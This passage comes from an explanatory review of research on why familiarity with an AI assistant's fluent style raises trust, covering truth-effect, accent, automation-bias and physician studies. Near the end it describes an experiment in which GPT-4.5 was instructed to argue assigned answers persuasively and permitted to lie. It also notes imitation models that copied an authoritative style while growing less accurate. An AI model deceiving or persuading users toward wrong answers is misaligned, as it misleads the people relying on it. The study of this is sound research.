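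Prejudice against foreigners might have produced the same pattern. To reduce that possibility, the researchers had participants first record some statements themselves, so they would understand that the speakers were only reading what the experimenter had written. In a second experiment, the researchers told 27 listeners that the study was about whether speech that is hard to understand is harder to believe. These listeners rated statements in a mild accent as no less true than those from native speakers, but still rated statements in a heavy accent as less true. As with the recall question, people seem able to discount a feeling once someone has pointed out its cause, though here only when the feeling was weak.

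If difficulty lowers belief, practice with an accent should raise it again. *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers* (Grabka and Lev-Ari, 2021) tested this with 220 native speakers of British English, who listened to eight short stories read either by British speakers or by Polish speakers of English. They then rated 50 new trivia statements, half in each accent, from 0 (false) to 100 (true). This is close to using an assistant, because the participants got used to a manner of speaking while hearing one set of content, then judged another.

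Exposure to the accent appeared to make listeners believe Polish-accented statements more. Listeners who had heard stories read by British speakers gave Polish-accented statements an average score of 38 and British ones 60. For those who had heard Polish readers, the averages were 44 and 58, a gap of 14 points instead of 22. This second group also transcribed Polish-accented sentences more accurately at the end, and Grabka and Lev-Ari calculated that this better comprehension accounted for 90.1% of the effect of exposure on belief. But the sentences in that test came from the stories, so this group was transcribing recordings they had already heard, and their scores may have exaggerated how much better they understood the accent. The 22-point gap is also surprisingly large, since Lev-Ari and Keysar's was only about 5% of their scale.

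*The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with the same recordings and a preregistered plan. Across 216 listeners, the average rating fell between 53 and 55 for both accents, whichever stories people had heard. There was no bias against the Polish accent, so exposure had no bias to reduce. The team rescaled each person's ratings, in case some had used only part of the scale, and still found no difference. Listeners with more stereotyped views of Polish migrants gave lower truth ratings to both accents.

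FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Barlow and colleagues' replication as the only one of the study and records it as failed. It may have failed because the new participants, recruited through a website for paid research, could apparently follow the Polish accent from the start, perhaps because they met many accents in daily life. In the original study, listeners who had heard only British stories transcribed 36 of 60 key words correctly, compared with 52 for those used to the accent. In the replication, both groups got about 50. The replication is therefore evidence against a general tendency to disbelieve accented speech, but it could not properly test whether practice makes people more likely to believe speech that is hard to follow.

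An assistant's prose is easy to read from the first day. If familiarity raises belief by making a speaker easier to understand, it should have little effect here, and the letting agent's several hundredth conversation should be hardly more convincing than her tenth. Familiarity could still raise belief in another way, for example by making her like the assistant more.

Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, compared the effects of accent and repetition. Sixty Italian listeners heard statements read either by 20 native speakers or by 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries, and later rated the truth of those statements and new ones on a six-point scale. Repetition raised ratings by 0.59 points for native speakers and 0.65 for foreign ones. On new statements, ratings for the two kinds of speaker differed by 0.08 points, which was not statistically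 significant. Each listener heard only one kind of speaker, which made the comparison between accents weaker than the one between old and new statements. The listeners also found the foreign speakers about as easy to understand as the native ones, so the experiment, like the replication, may not have made the statements hard enough to process.

Other attempts to find this effect have had mixed results. Lorenzoni and colleagues list two earlier studies that did not find that people believed accented statements less, one of them a direct attempt to repeat Lev-Ari and Keysar's experiment, and two that partly confirmed the effect. In their own experiment, which used written statements, people gave more credit to statements they thought came from a foreigner, perhaps because they assumed a foreigner would know things they didn't. Because the effect can vanish or reverse with the setting, it is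 a poor basis for predicting how readers will respond to an assistant.

Two studies are relevant to whether better evidence about a speaker overrides the effect of accent, though they measured trust in the speaker rather than belief in statements. In *Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener*, Chinese participants making simulated hiring and investment decisions were less willing to trust strangers with a Henan regional accent than strangers with a mainstream Mandarin one. The difference disappeared with acquaintances, perhaps because participants relied on what they knew about the person instead of a superficial cue. In *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*, by Torre, White and colleagues (2023), players in an investment game trusted a simulated partner more if it had a standard accent, and continued to do so as evidence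 built up about how the partner behaved. However, a standard accent is both familiar and prestigious, and the study can't show which of these qualities influenced the players.

### Familiar spoken voices in machines

Many AI assistants now talk, and a synthetic voice can stay the same for years. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, a systematic review covering both people and machines, concludes that the sound of a voice influences first impressions of trustworthiness. Those impressions form before listeners have had time to become familiar with the voice. The review also cautions that findings often remain inconclusive when researchers don't sufficiently consider listeners' backgrounds and situations.

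People probably know their own voice best. In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) used speaker-verification software to measure how closely other people's voices resembled each listener's. Listeners found voices similar to their own more trustworthy and likeable. Average voices had no such advantage, even though they are close to what people usually hear and so might be easy to process. Ease of processing alone therefore doesn't explain the preference, but a liking for people who resemble oneself might.

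*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) comes closer to the case of an assistant. It started from the idea that a familiar voice reminds listeners of what they know about its owner, so people might be more willing to engage with an artificial character that has such a voice. But the paper also identifies conditions under which cloning a familiar voice is unlikely to improve how people judge a character, and may backfire. Because a clone of a friend's voice also carries the friend's reputation, even a clear benefit would not show that hearing a voice often is enough to make people trust it. Testing that would require a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody the listeners know, and a comparison between listeners who have heard it for weeks and listeners who have never heard it.

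## When is familiarity good evidence of reliability?

People probably wouldn't rely on familiarity so readily if it usually misled them. Familiarity is good evidence when how often people encounter something is related to the quality they want to judge. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities can often guess correctly that it is the larger one, because newspapers write more about large cities. There may be a similar link for AI assistants, since people tend to drop tools that fail them, but it is weaker than it looks.

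### Guessing from the name that comes first

Suppose a quiz contestant must say which of two German companies has the higher revenue. If she has heard of only one, she can pick that one, a rule psychologists call the recognition heuristic. If she has heard of both, she can use the fluency heuristic and pick the name she recognised faster. Fluency here means how easily she retrieves a name from memory, not how easily she reads a sentence.

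In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) tested how often this rule gives the right answer. Two of them had proposed it in 2005, using a computer model of memory in which a person retrieves a name faster the more often and the more recently they have encountered it. Large companies appear in the news more than small ones, so how quickly someone recognises a company's name is some evidence of its size, even if they have never seen its accounts.

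The team timed 160 students at the University of Basel as they indicated whether they had heard of American cities, German companies, music artists, athletes and billionaires. The researchers then paired names that a student had recognised, using only pairs whose recognition times differed by at least a tenth of a second. They counted how often the name recognised faster also had the larger population, revenue, record sales or wealth. The proportion of pairs in which it did is the cue's validity, and guessing would give 0.50. Recognition speed gave 0.66 for cities, 0.58 for companies and for music artists, and values in between for athletes and billionaires.

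The rule of choosing whichever name is recognized faster beats guessing, but even for cities it is wrong a third of the time. It works better when the difference in recognition speed is large. In a second study, the city recognized faster was the bigger one in 55% of pairs with a small difference and 71% of pairs with a large one. Recognition was a better guide when people had heard of only one of the two cities, which was then the bigger one in 82% of pairs.

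The rule fails when people know a name for an unrelated reason. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) gives the example of Chernobyl, which is famous for its nuclear accident, not its size. People seem able to allow for this when they know why a name is familiar, but they may find it harder when the familiarity comes from their own habits. The letting agent has seen her assistant's style more often than any other because she opens the same program every morning. Her familiarity with it is evidence of accuracy only if accuracy affected her decision to choose the program or to keep using it.

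### Why an easy statement might be true

Reber and Unkelbach also defend ease as a sign of truth. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

If repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, then among the statements a person has met before, the ones that feel easy are true as often as the rest. When 90% of the statements someone has met are true, so are 90% of the ones that feel easy, and believing them is better than guessing.

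They give two main reasons for thinking that people encounter more true statements than false ones. The first is that speakers usually say what they believe. The second is that a fact such as the Great Pyramid's present height has one correct figure and many possible wrong ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one, unless a specific error has spread widely.

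The cancellation also exposes a weakness in the argument, which is that ease doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones among those a person has already encountered. An easy statement is 90% likely to be true only because any statement this person has encountered is 90% likely to be true. Ease is informative when the comparison includes statements the person has never encountered. In an example from a reviewer of the paper, one possible statement in 1,000 is true, and a third of the true statements feel easy, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. Ease then raises the probability of truth from 0.1% to about 25%.

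An assistant's answer is usually a new statement in a familiar form, so it doesn't fit neatly into either case. Reber and Unkelbach accept that a familiar structure can make a new statement easier to process. But they doubt that this kind of ease indicates truth, because a false statement can easily resemble true ones. They knew of no research on the question.

### Learning what ease means

If people learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, different experience should teach them the opposite. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this by training people with obviously true or false statements, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. Some participants saw all the true statements in strong, legible colours and all the false ones in faint colours, while others saw the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure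 statements, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. Those who had learned that legible statements were false rated the faint ones truer. In another experiment, the effect of this training carried over from colour to repetition, and participants judged statements they had seen before less likely to be true than new ones.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found people's response to repetition much harder to retrain than their response to colour. Users of AI assistants might therefore find it harder to learn to discount a familiar style. In the first experiment, one group of students learned from feedback that every repeated statement was false and every new one true. When the feedback stopped, they still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones. The same training worked for a second group when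 it used legible and faint colours instead of repetition. They called 46% of the legible statements true and 51% of the faint ones.

In Silva and colleagues' second experiment, 47 students learned about colour and then judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. Students trained to distrust legible print did so, but they favoured repeated statements even more than the other students did. Silva and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of hearing mostly true things makes people associate repetition with truth too strongly for a short session to undo. The samples were small, and two experiments do not settle the conflict with Unkelbach's result, but they suggest that a user would need a lot of feedback before an assistant's familiar manner stopped reassuring her.

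People can nevertheless interpret repetition in more than one way. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repeated information seems both truer and more fake to people. According to the paper, this supports the view that people interpret repetition through what they have learned about the world, and counts against the view that information simply looks better when it is easier to process.

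### What continued use can show

Gefen (2000), in *E-commerce*, applied Luhmann's distinction between familiarity and trust to buying books online, which was then still new to many people. In a survey of 217 potential customers, familiarity with an internet bookseller and trust in it both influenced people's intentions to look for books there and to buy them. A survey like this cannot easily establish whether familiarity or the intention to buy came first, since someone who already means to buy has a reason to get to know the shop.

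Familiarity, as Gefen used the term, included knowing the seller's processes as well as the seller. A customer who knows how ordering normally works can tell when something has gone wrong, which is more useful than recognising the shop's logo. The letting agent would have similar knowledge if she knew whether her assistant had looked up the current law or answered from memory. Someone can be thoroughly used to an assistant's tone without knowing this.

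There is another reason why a familiar shop deserves some trust. Customers whose books never arrive stop ordering, so the shops people keep using should be better than average. The same could be true of assistants, and a calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this would be worth. Suppose half of all assistants are reliable, so that a new user should put the probability that hers is reliable at 0.5. Suppose also that after a month 80% of users with a reliable assistant are still using it, but only 40% of users with an unreliable one. For a user who has stayed:

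P(reliable | still in use) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.67

The drop to 40% assumes that users catch many of the errors. Perhaps a fifth of users give up any assistant for reasons such as price, and half of the rest leave an unreliable one because of its mistakes. If users seldom notice mistakes, and only a tenth of the rest leave because of them, 72% are still using the unreliable assistant after a month. The probability that an assistant still in use is reliable then rises only from 0.5 to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.36), or 0.53. If staying does not depend on accuracy at all, for example because an employer chose the assistant, the probability remains 0.5 however familiar the assistant becomes.

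The letting agent has used her assistant for a year. Small amounts of evidence can add up over that time, but less than they would if each month were an independent test. A user who can't tell in January that a notice period is wrong probably can't tell in June either. If the months were independent, twelve of them would raise the probability that the assistant is reliable from 0.5 to 0.78, even if 72% of users kept an unreliable assistant each month.

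For the same reason, her year of use is decent evidence that the assistant is reliable with spreadsheet formulas, because she would have noticed failures and stopped using it. It is weak evidence about tenancy law, except to the extent that skill with spreadsheets predicts skill with law.

### Why the cue is weaker for language models

In the calculation, all the evidence comes from users' decisions to keep using the assistant, and a familiar style is at best a sign that a user has made that decision. With people, a polished manner could also be evidence in itself, because it was hard to acquire. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that articulate prose used to be an imperfect sign of competence because it required education and editing. Language models now let people produce such prose with little effort, so a writer who knows nothing about a subject can sound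 as polished as an expert.

Their experiment suggests that polish does little to help readers judge whether a text is true. They asked 81 people without expert knowledge of the topics to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The invented summaries matched the true ones in length and tone, and one of them attributed the origin of silk production to a Hua Dynasty that never existed. When participants had no information about where the summaries came from or what evidence supported them, they rated the invented ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

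The topics complicate this comparison. Without labels, participants saw a true summary about quantum computing but invented ones about silk and matcha, and quantum computing may sound less believable. The experiment suggests that readers could not find the fabrications when all the prose was polished, but it included no badly written texts, so it cannot show how much the polish added to their belief.

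A cue must also vary with what it is supposed to indicate. Hertwig and colleagues asked students which of two names they had recognised faster. When the difference was under a tenth of a second, the students were right only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The letting agent has a similar difficulty deciding which answers to check if the assistant's style hardly changes between its strong and weak subjects.

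Style can also be copied. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest demonstration. It describes imitations built from models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The training material included conversations that users had shared online and answers that ChatGPT bots had given in public chat channels.

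About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it learned to imitate ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, so it became less accurate while acquiring a style that raters liked.

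The team also measured style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked about a machine learning technique, the best imitation gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

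These results do not show that the raters trusted a style they already knew. Gudibande and colleagues did not record how much the raters had used ChatGPT, and a confident, tidy answer may please people who have never seen one like it. The raters also responded to quality, since they preferred imitations built on larger models. The models date from 2023 and are long out of date, so we can't assume the same accuracy gap in current ones. Still, training can transfer a style without the accuracy that people associate with it. A developer can do something similar by giving a new model an existing assistant's style.

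### What regular users can still learn

A user who checks some of the answers gets much better evidence than one who just keeps using the assistant. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the letting agent thinks her assistant is right about tenancy law either 95% or 70% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. She picks ten of its answers at random, looks up the law and finds all ten correct. The better assistant would get all ten right 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and the worse one 3% of the time (0.70¹⁰). The probability that hers is the better one therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.95, a far larger increase than a month of use produced even when users caught many of the errors.

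To learn how reliable an assistant is on tenancy law, a user has to check answers chosen at random, or at least not only those that are easy to verify, and the result won't apply to every subject. A regular user has more chances to make these checks than a newcomer. If she has made them over a year, she may be right to trust the assistant, and her trust will have grown alongside her familiarity without depending on it.

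A steady style might also help by making unusual answers stand out. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which ease had its strongest effects when it was unexpected. In one of them, participants read real words, pronounceable nonsense such as "hension" and awkward strings such as "stofwus". Later they were most likely to mistake a new item for one they had seen if it was pronounceable nonsense. Real words were easier to read, but people expect them to be. Ease also affects truth ratings most when an easy statement follows harder ones.

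If this applies to style, someone who expects smooth prose may find another smooth answer less persuasive than a newcomer would, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity keeps adding to trust. A familiar user may also be quicker to notice when a normally definite assistant gives a vague answer. None of these experiments involved an assistant, though. Noticing a change of style helps only if mistakes tend to come with one, and the wrong notice period came in the assistant's usual style.

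## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

Someone who has checked many of an assistant's answers and found them right has good reason to check less often. Pilots and plant operators were in this position decades before chatbots existed, and psychologists who studied them described two ways it can go wrong. In automation complacency, a person doesn't monitor a machine closely enough to notice when it fails. In automation bias, a person follows a machine's advice, or takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well, instead of checking. The letting agent is complacent if she stops opening the statute. She would show automation bias most clearly if she copied "two months" into the letter even though the correct period was on the desk in front of her.

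### Missed failures and false prompts

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. In a flight simulation on a desktop computer, 40 people steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same, either high or low, through four half-hour sessions for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

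After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had performed consistently were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had varied. Some of the consistent routines performed poorly, so predictable performance may make people less attentive even when it isn't good. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to occur only when other tasks compete for attention, as they do for most office workers.

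In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. During the flights, they also had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events and prompted the wrong action for six others.

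Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts (errors of commission), even though gauges they knew to be right contradicted those prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

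The students underestimated the aid. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Skitka writes in the discussion that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the reported correlations are in the opposite direction. Students who recalled more wrong prompts tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). This doesn't prove that a low opinion of the aid protected them, because anyone who spots a wrong prompt will both ignore it and remember it. Following wrong prompts correlated most strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

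Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down, though they later said that the warning alone would not have justified it.

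In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices, and depend partly on where people direct their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error, but adds that they may also do so because they consider the machine's judgement better than their own. A pilot who never looks at the other fire indicators needs a different remedy from one who looks at them but trusts the computer more.

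### A sensible inference that goes too far

Lee and See point out that trust guides how much people rely on a machine when it is too complex for them to understand completely. A person who checked every output would gain little from the machine, so skipping a check is often the right decision.

Suppose a check takes five minutes, and an error that slips through takes ten hours to fix. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 5/600, or one in 120. After *n* right answers and no wrong ones, a standard estimate of the chance that the next answer is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2), which assumes that every error rate seemed equally likely at the start. If the letting agent has had 200 working spreadsheet formulas in a row, her estimate is 1/202, so she can reasonably stop testing them. If she has looked up ten answers on tenancy law and found them all correct, her estimate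 is 1/12, ten times the threshold, so checking is still worthwhile.

She would be wrong to use the 200 formulas to decide whether to look up the notice period. It is reasonable to infer that a machine that has worked will probably keep working, but she would be applying that inference to a subject her evidence doesn't cover.

A person can become familiar with an assistant's style without any record of its accuracy. If someone had used the assistant only for small talk, and its familiar manner led her to skip a check on a point of law, she would have had no evidence of its accuracy to begin with, so she would not be extending a sound inference too far.

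Most experiments on automation can't separate these two errors, because people get used to a machine while they learn how well it performs. Parasuraman and colleagues come closest to separating them. Their participants spent equal time with the same kind of simulation, so the difference in results between steady and varying reliability must come from how the automated routine performed, not from familiarity with the display. But complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, and growing familiarity with the display during that time may have contributed.

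Skitka's students had only ten minutes of practice before the test flights began, so automation bias evidently doesn't require long experience with a machine. But the experimenters had told the students that the aid was highly reliable, which gave them a reason to trust it before they had used it.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion rated how suspicious the mammogram looked on the standard scale. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell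 from 82.3% to 45.5%. This looks like complacency built on ten good results, but all the radiologists saw those ten, so the study cannot show how much they mattered. Some might have deferred to a wrong suggestion even on the first mammogram.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid for diagnosing faults before it first failed. People who worked with it longer before that failure had also seen it succeed more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of those successes. That would have required people who spent just as long with the aid without finding out whether it was right.

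### What an error does to trust

Reichenbach and colleagues also compared people experiencing the aid's first failure with people experiencing its second, and found that failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. If this holds for AI assistants, one error that a user notices could undo the effect of many uneventful weeks, though the effect of a failure may be narrow.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people in 2008 to run a simulated plant with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while others only heard that failures might occur. The first group later relied less on the aid to alert them and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no more careful about its diagnoses and no less likely to follow wrong ones. A study of 24 people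 could easily miss a modest improvement, but the pattern makes sense, because this group's training had shown them failures of the alarm and not of the diagnoses. Similarly, a broken formula might teach the letting agent to test formulas without making her any more likely to look up the law.

Warnings can help a little even without a failure. In a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, those who learned what errors of omission and commission are, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 of six wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. Neither an instruction to verify every prompt nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference, and working with a second crew member didn't help either.

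People's trust after an error also depends on when it happened and how bad it was. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels from a simulated AI classifier. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The error was either mild or severe and came at the start, at the end or at a random point. A control group saw no errors.

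Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Those who saw a severe error on the last image gave it 2.72 on average, and those who saw a mild error there gave it 3.35. In both cases the classifier had been right 13 times out of 14. One participant wrote that it had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one." Trusting the classifier less after a severe error is reasonable, since such an error would do more harm. Letting an error's timing affect trust is harder to justify, because the classifier is equally accurate whether it errs on the first image or the last.

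The evidence that an error's timing matters is fairly weak. Individual comparisons between conditions reached significance only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the control group, the interaction between severity and timing was no longer significant (*p* = 0.08). They also asked about trust straight after the last image, when a late error was fresh in people's minds, and did not measure whether anyone relied on the classifier less. Participants could also see that a label was wrong, unlike the letting agent, who could not see that the notice period was wrong.

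### Doctors and language models

The best recent experiments on automation bias with language models involve doctors, whose diagnoses researchers can score against a known answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

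Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was presumably about 28 points. Physicians could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's digest of new research.

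The trial shows that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than right advice. But it had no group working without AI, so some physicians given wrong advice may only have lacked the help others received and made errors they would have made anyway. *NEJM Clinician* asks how vulnerable doctors are to a "fluency trap", but both groups received advice from ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT's fluent style affected the result.

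Doctors and models can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) checked for this by recording the model's suggestions even when doctors couldn't see them. When the model was wrong, doctors' diagnoses matched its suggestion in 56.9% of cases where they saw it and 40.4% where it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Counting every match as automation bias would have exaggerated the problem several times over.

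Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by recording each doctor's own answer first. They asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each about skin disease. After answering alone, a physician saw an assistant's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported the answer, then kept or changed the original choice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 110 times and from the right answer to a wrong one 23 times.

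In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no cited passage seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked convincing. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been readier to see support for a different one. Still, these physicians gave up their own answers mostly when they thought they had seen evidence for the assistant's, rather than deferring to it regardless.

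The physicians also never learned whether the assistant had been right, so they could not track its accuracy. The experiment did not vary how well they knew its style, either. Their deference must have come from what they expected beforehand or from what was on the screen.

What an AI model shows on the screen can greatly affect how much people rely on it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time when the model gave its standard output, and 63% to 80% when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. The formats differed in content as well as appearance, so this is not a clean test of style, but it does suggest that presentation can affect reliance even without long familiarity with the model. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation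 bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

Doctors, like the participants in Skitka's experiment, may follow a machine even if they don't think highly of it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. They did so regardless of how reliable they thought the system was, so a survey of their trust would not have predicted which physicians the error affected.

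Other studies give lower figures, partly because they count differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample with an AI aid that was not a language model. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The same calculation gives 3% for Chanda and colleagues' physicians, counting all 23 changes from right to wrong. Both percentages are shares of all assessments, including the many in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned the pathologists' correct judgements, but it made their estimates less accurate when they followed wrong advice.

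Doctors can also rely on a model too little, which Lee and See call disuse. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a trial in working clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 alerts that a language model had raised when it judged something in a clinician's notes incorrect or harmful. They rated 92% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. These alerts contradicted something the clinician had already written, and people may resist that more than advice they have asked for. The letting agent, by contrast, had asked about the notice period and had no answer of her own.

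## Do people notice when an AI assistant is repeatedly wrong?

If the assistant had already misled the letting agent about tenancy law several times before she asked about the notice period, she might have learned to be wary. People do learn this when they get ground-truth feedback, which means finding out the right answer from another source soon after the advice. Without that feedback, they may not learn it at all.

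The best evidence comes from four preregistered experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a series of questions with an advisor whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

### Five questions and an advisor

Each participant first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, by choosing between two options and rating their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether a swimming pool's water level goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the boat into the pool (it goes down). The questions were hard, and students who tried them beforehand got only 47% right.

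The experimenters then picked five of these questions for each participant to discuss with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Two were the questions the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and two were the ones they had answered incorrectly with the most confidence. In the first experiment, the fifth was one they had been unsure about.

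For each question, the experimenters gave the model an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct. Participants could talk to it for up to five minutes before giving a final answer. In the first experiment, they took just over one minute on average.

On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often people switched to its answer.

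In every group, the advisor agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. An advisor that was always right agreed with the participant's two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while one that was always wrong did the reverse.

This balance matters because people who can't check a source tend to judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In 20 cases where people tend to feel sure of their predictions, a model agreed with the prediction most people make 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. When people knew nothing else about the model's performance, the level of agreement affected how much they later relied on it. Once they had learned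 its overall accuracy, they mostly used that to decide how much to rely on it. In Jones and colleagues' study, every advisor agreed with participants equally often, so participants could learn nothing from the amount of agreement.

### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, they adopted the advisor's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference between the always-right and always-wrong advisors was statistically clear, but the smaller differences between neighbouring groups were less certain. Among the questions on which advisor and participant disagreed, the always-right advisor persuaded participants 80% of the time on the first and 95% on the fourth, while the always-wrong advisor's rate fell from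 56% to 35%.

Even so, 61% is a lot for an advisor that has just been wrong four times. Some participants would have switched by chance, because people who are unsure of an answer may change it anyway. The researchers estimated the rate of chance switching as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This ranges from zero for someone who is certain to 50% for someone with no confidence. The average was about 40%, lower than the 61% observed, so the always-wrong advisor still had some influence. With only two options, a participant who expected it to be wrong again should have kept their own answer every time.

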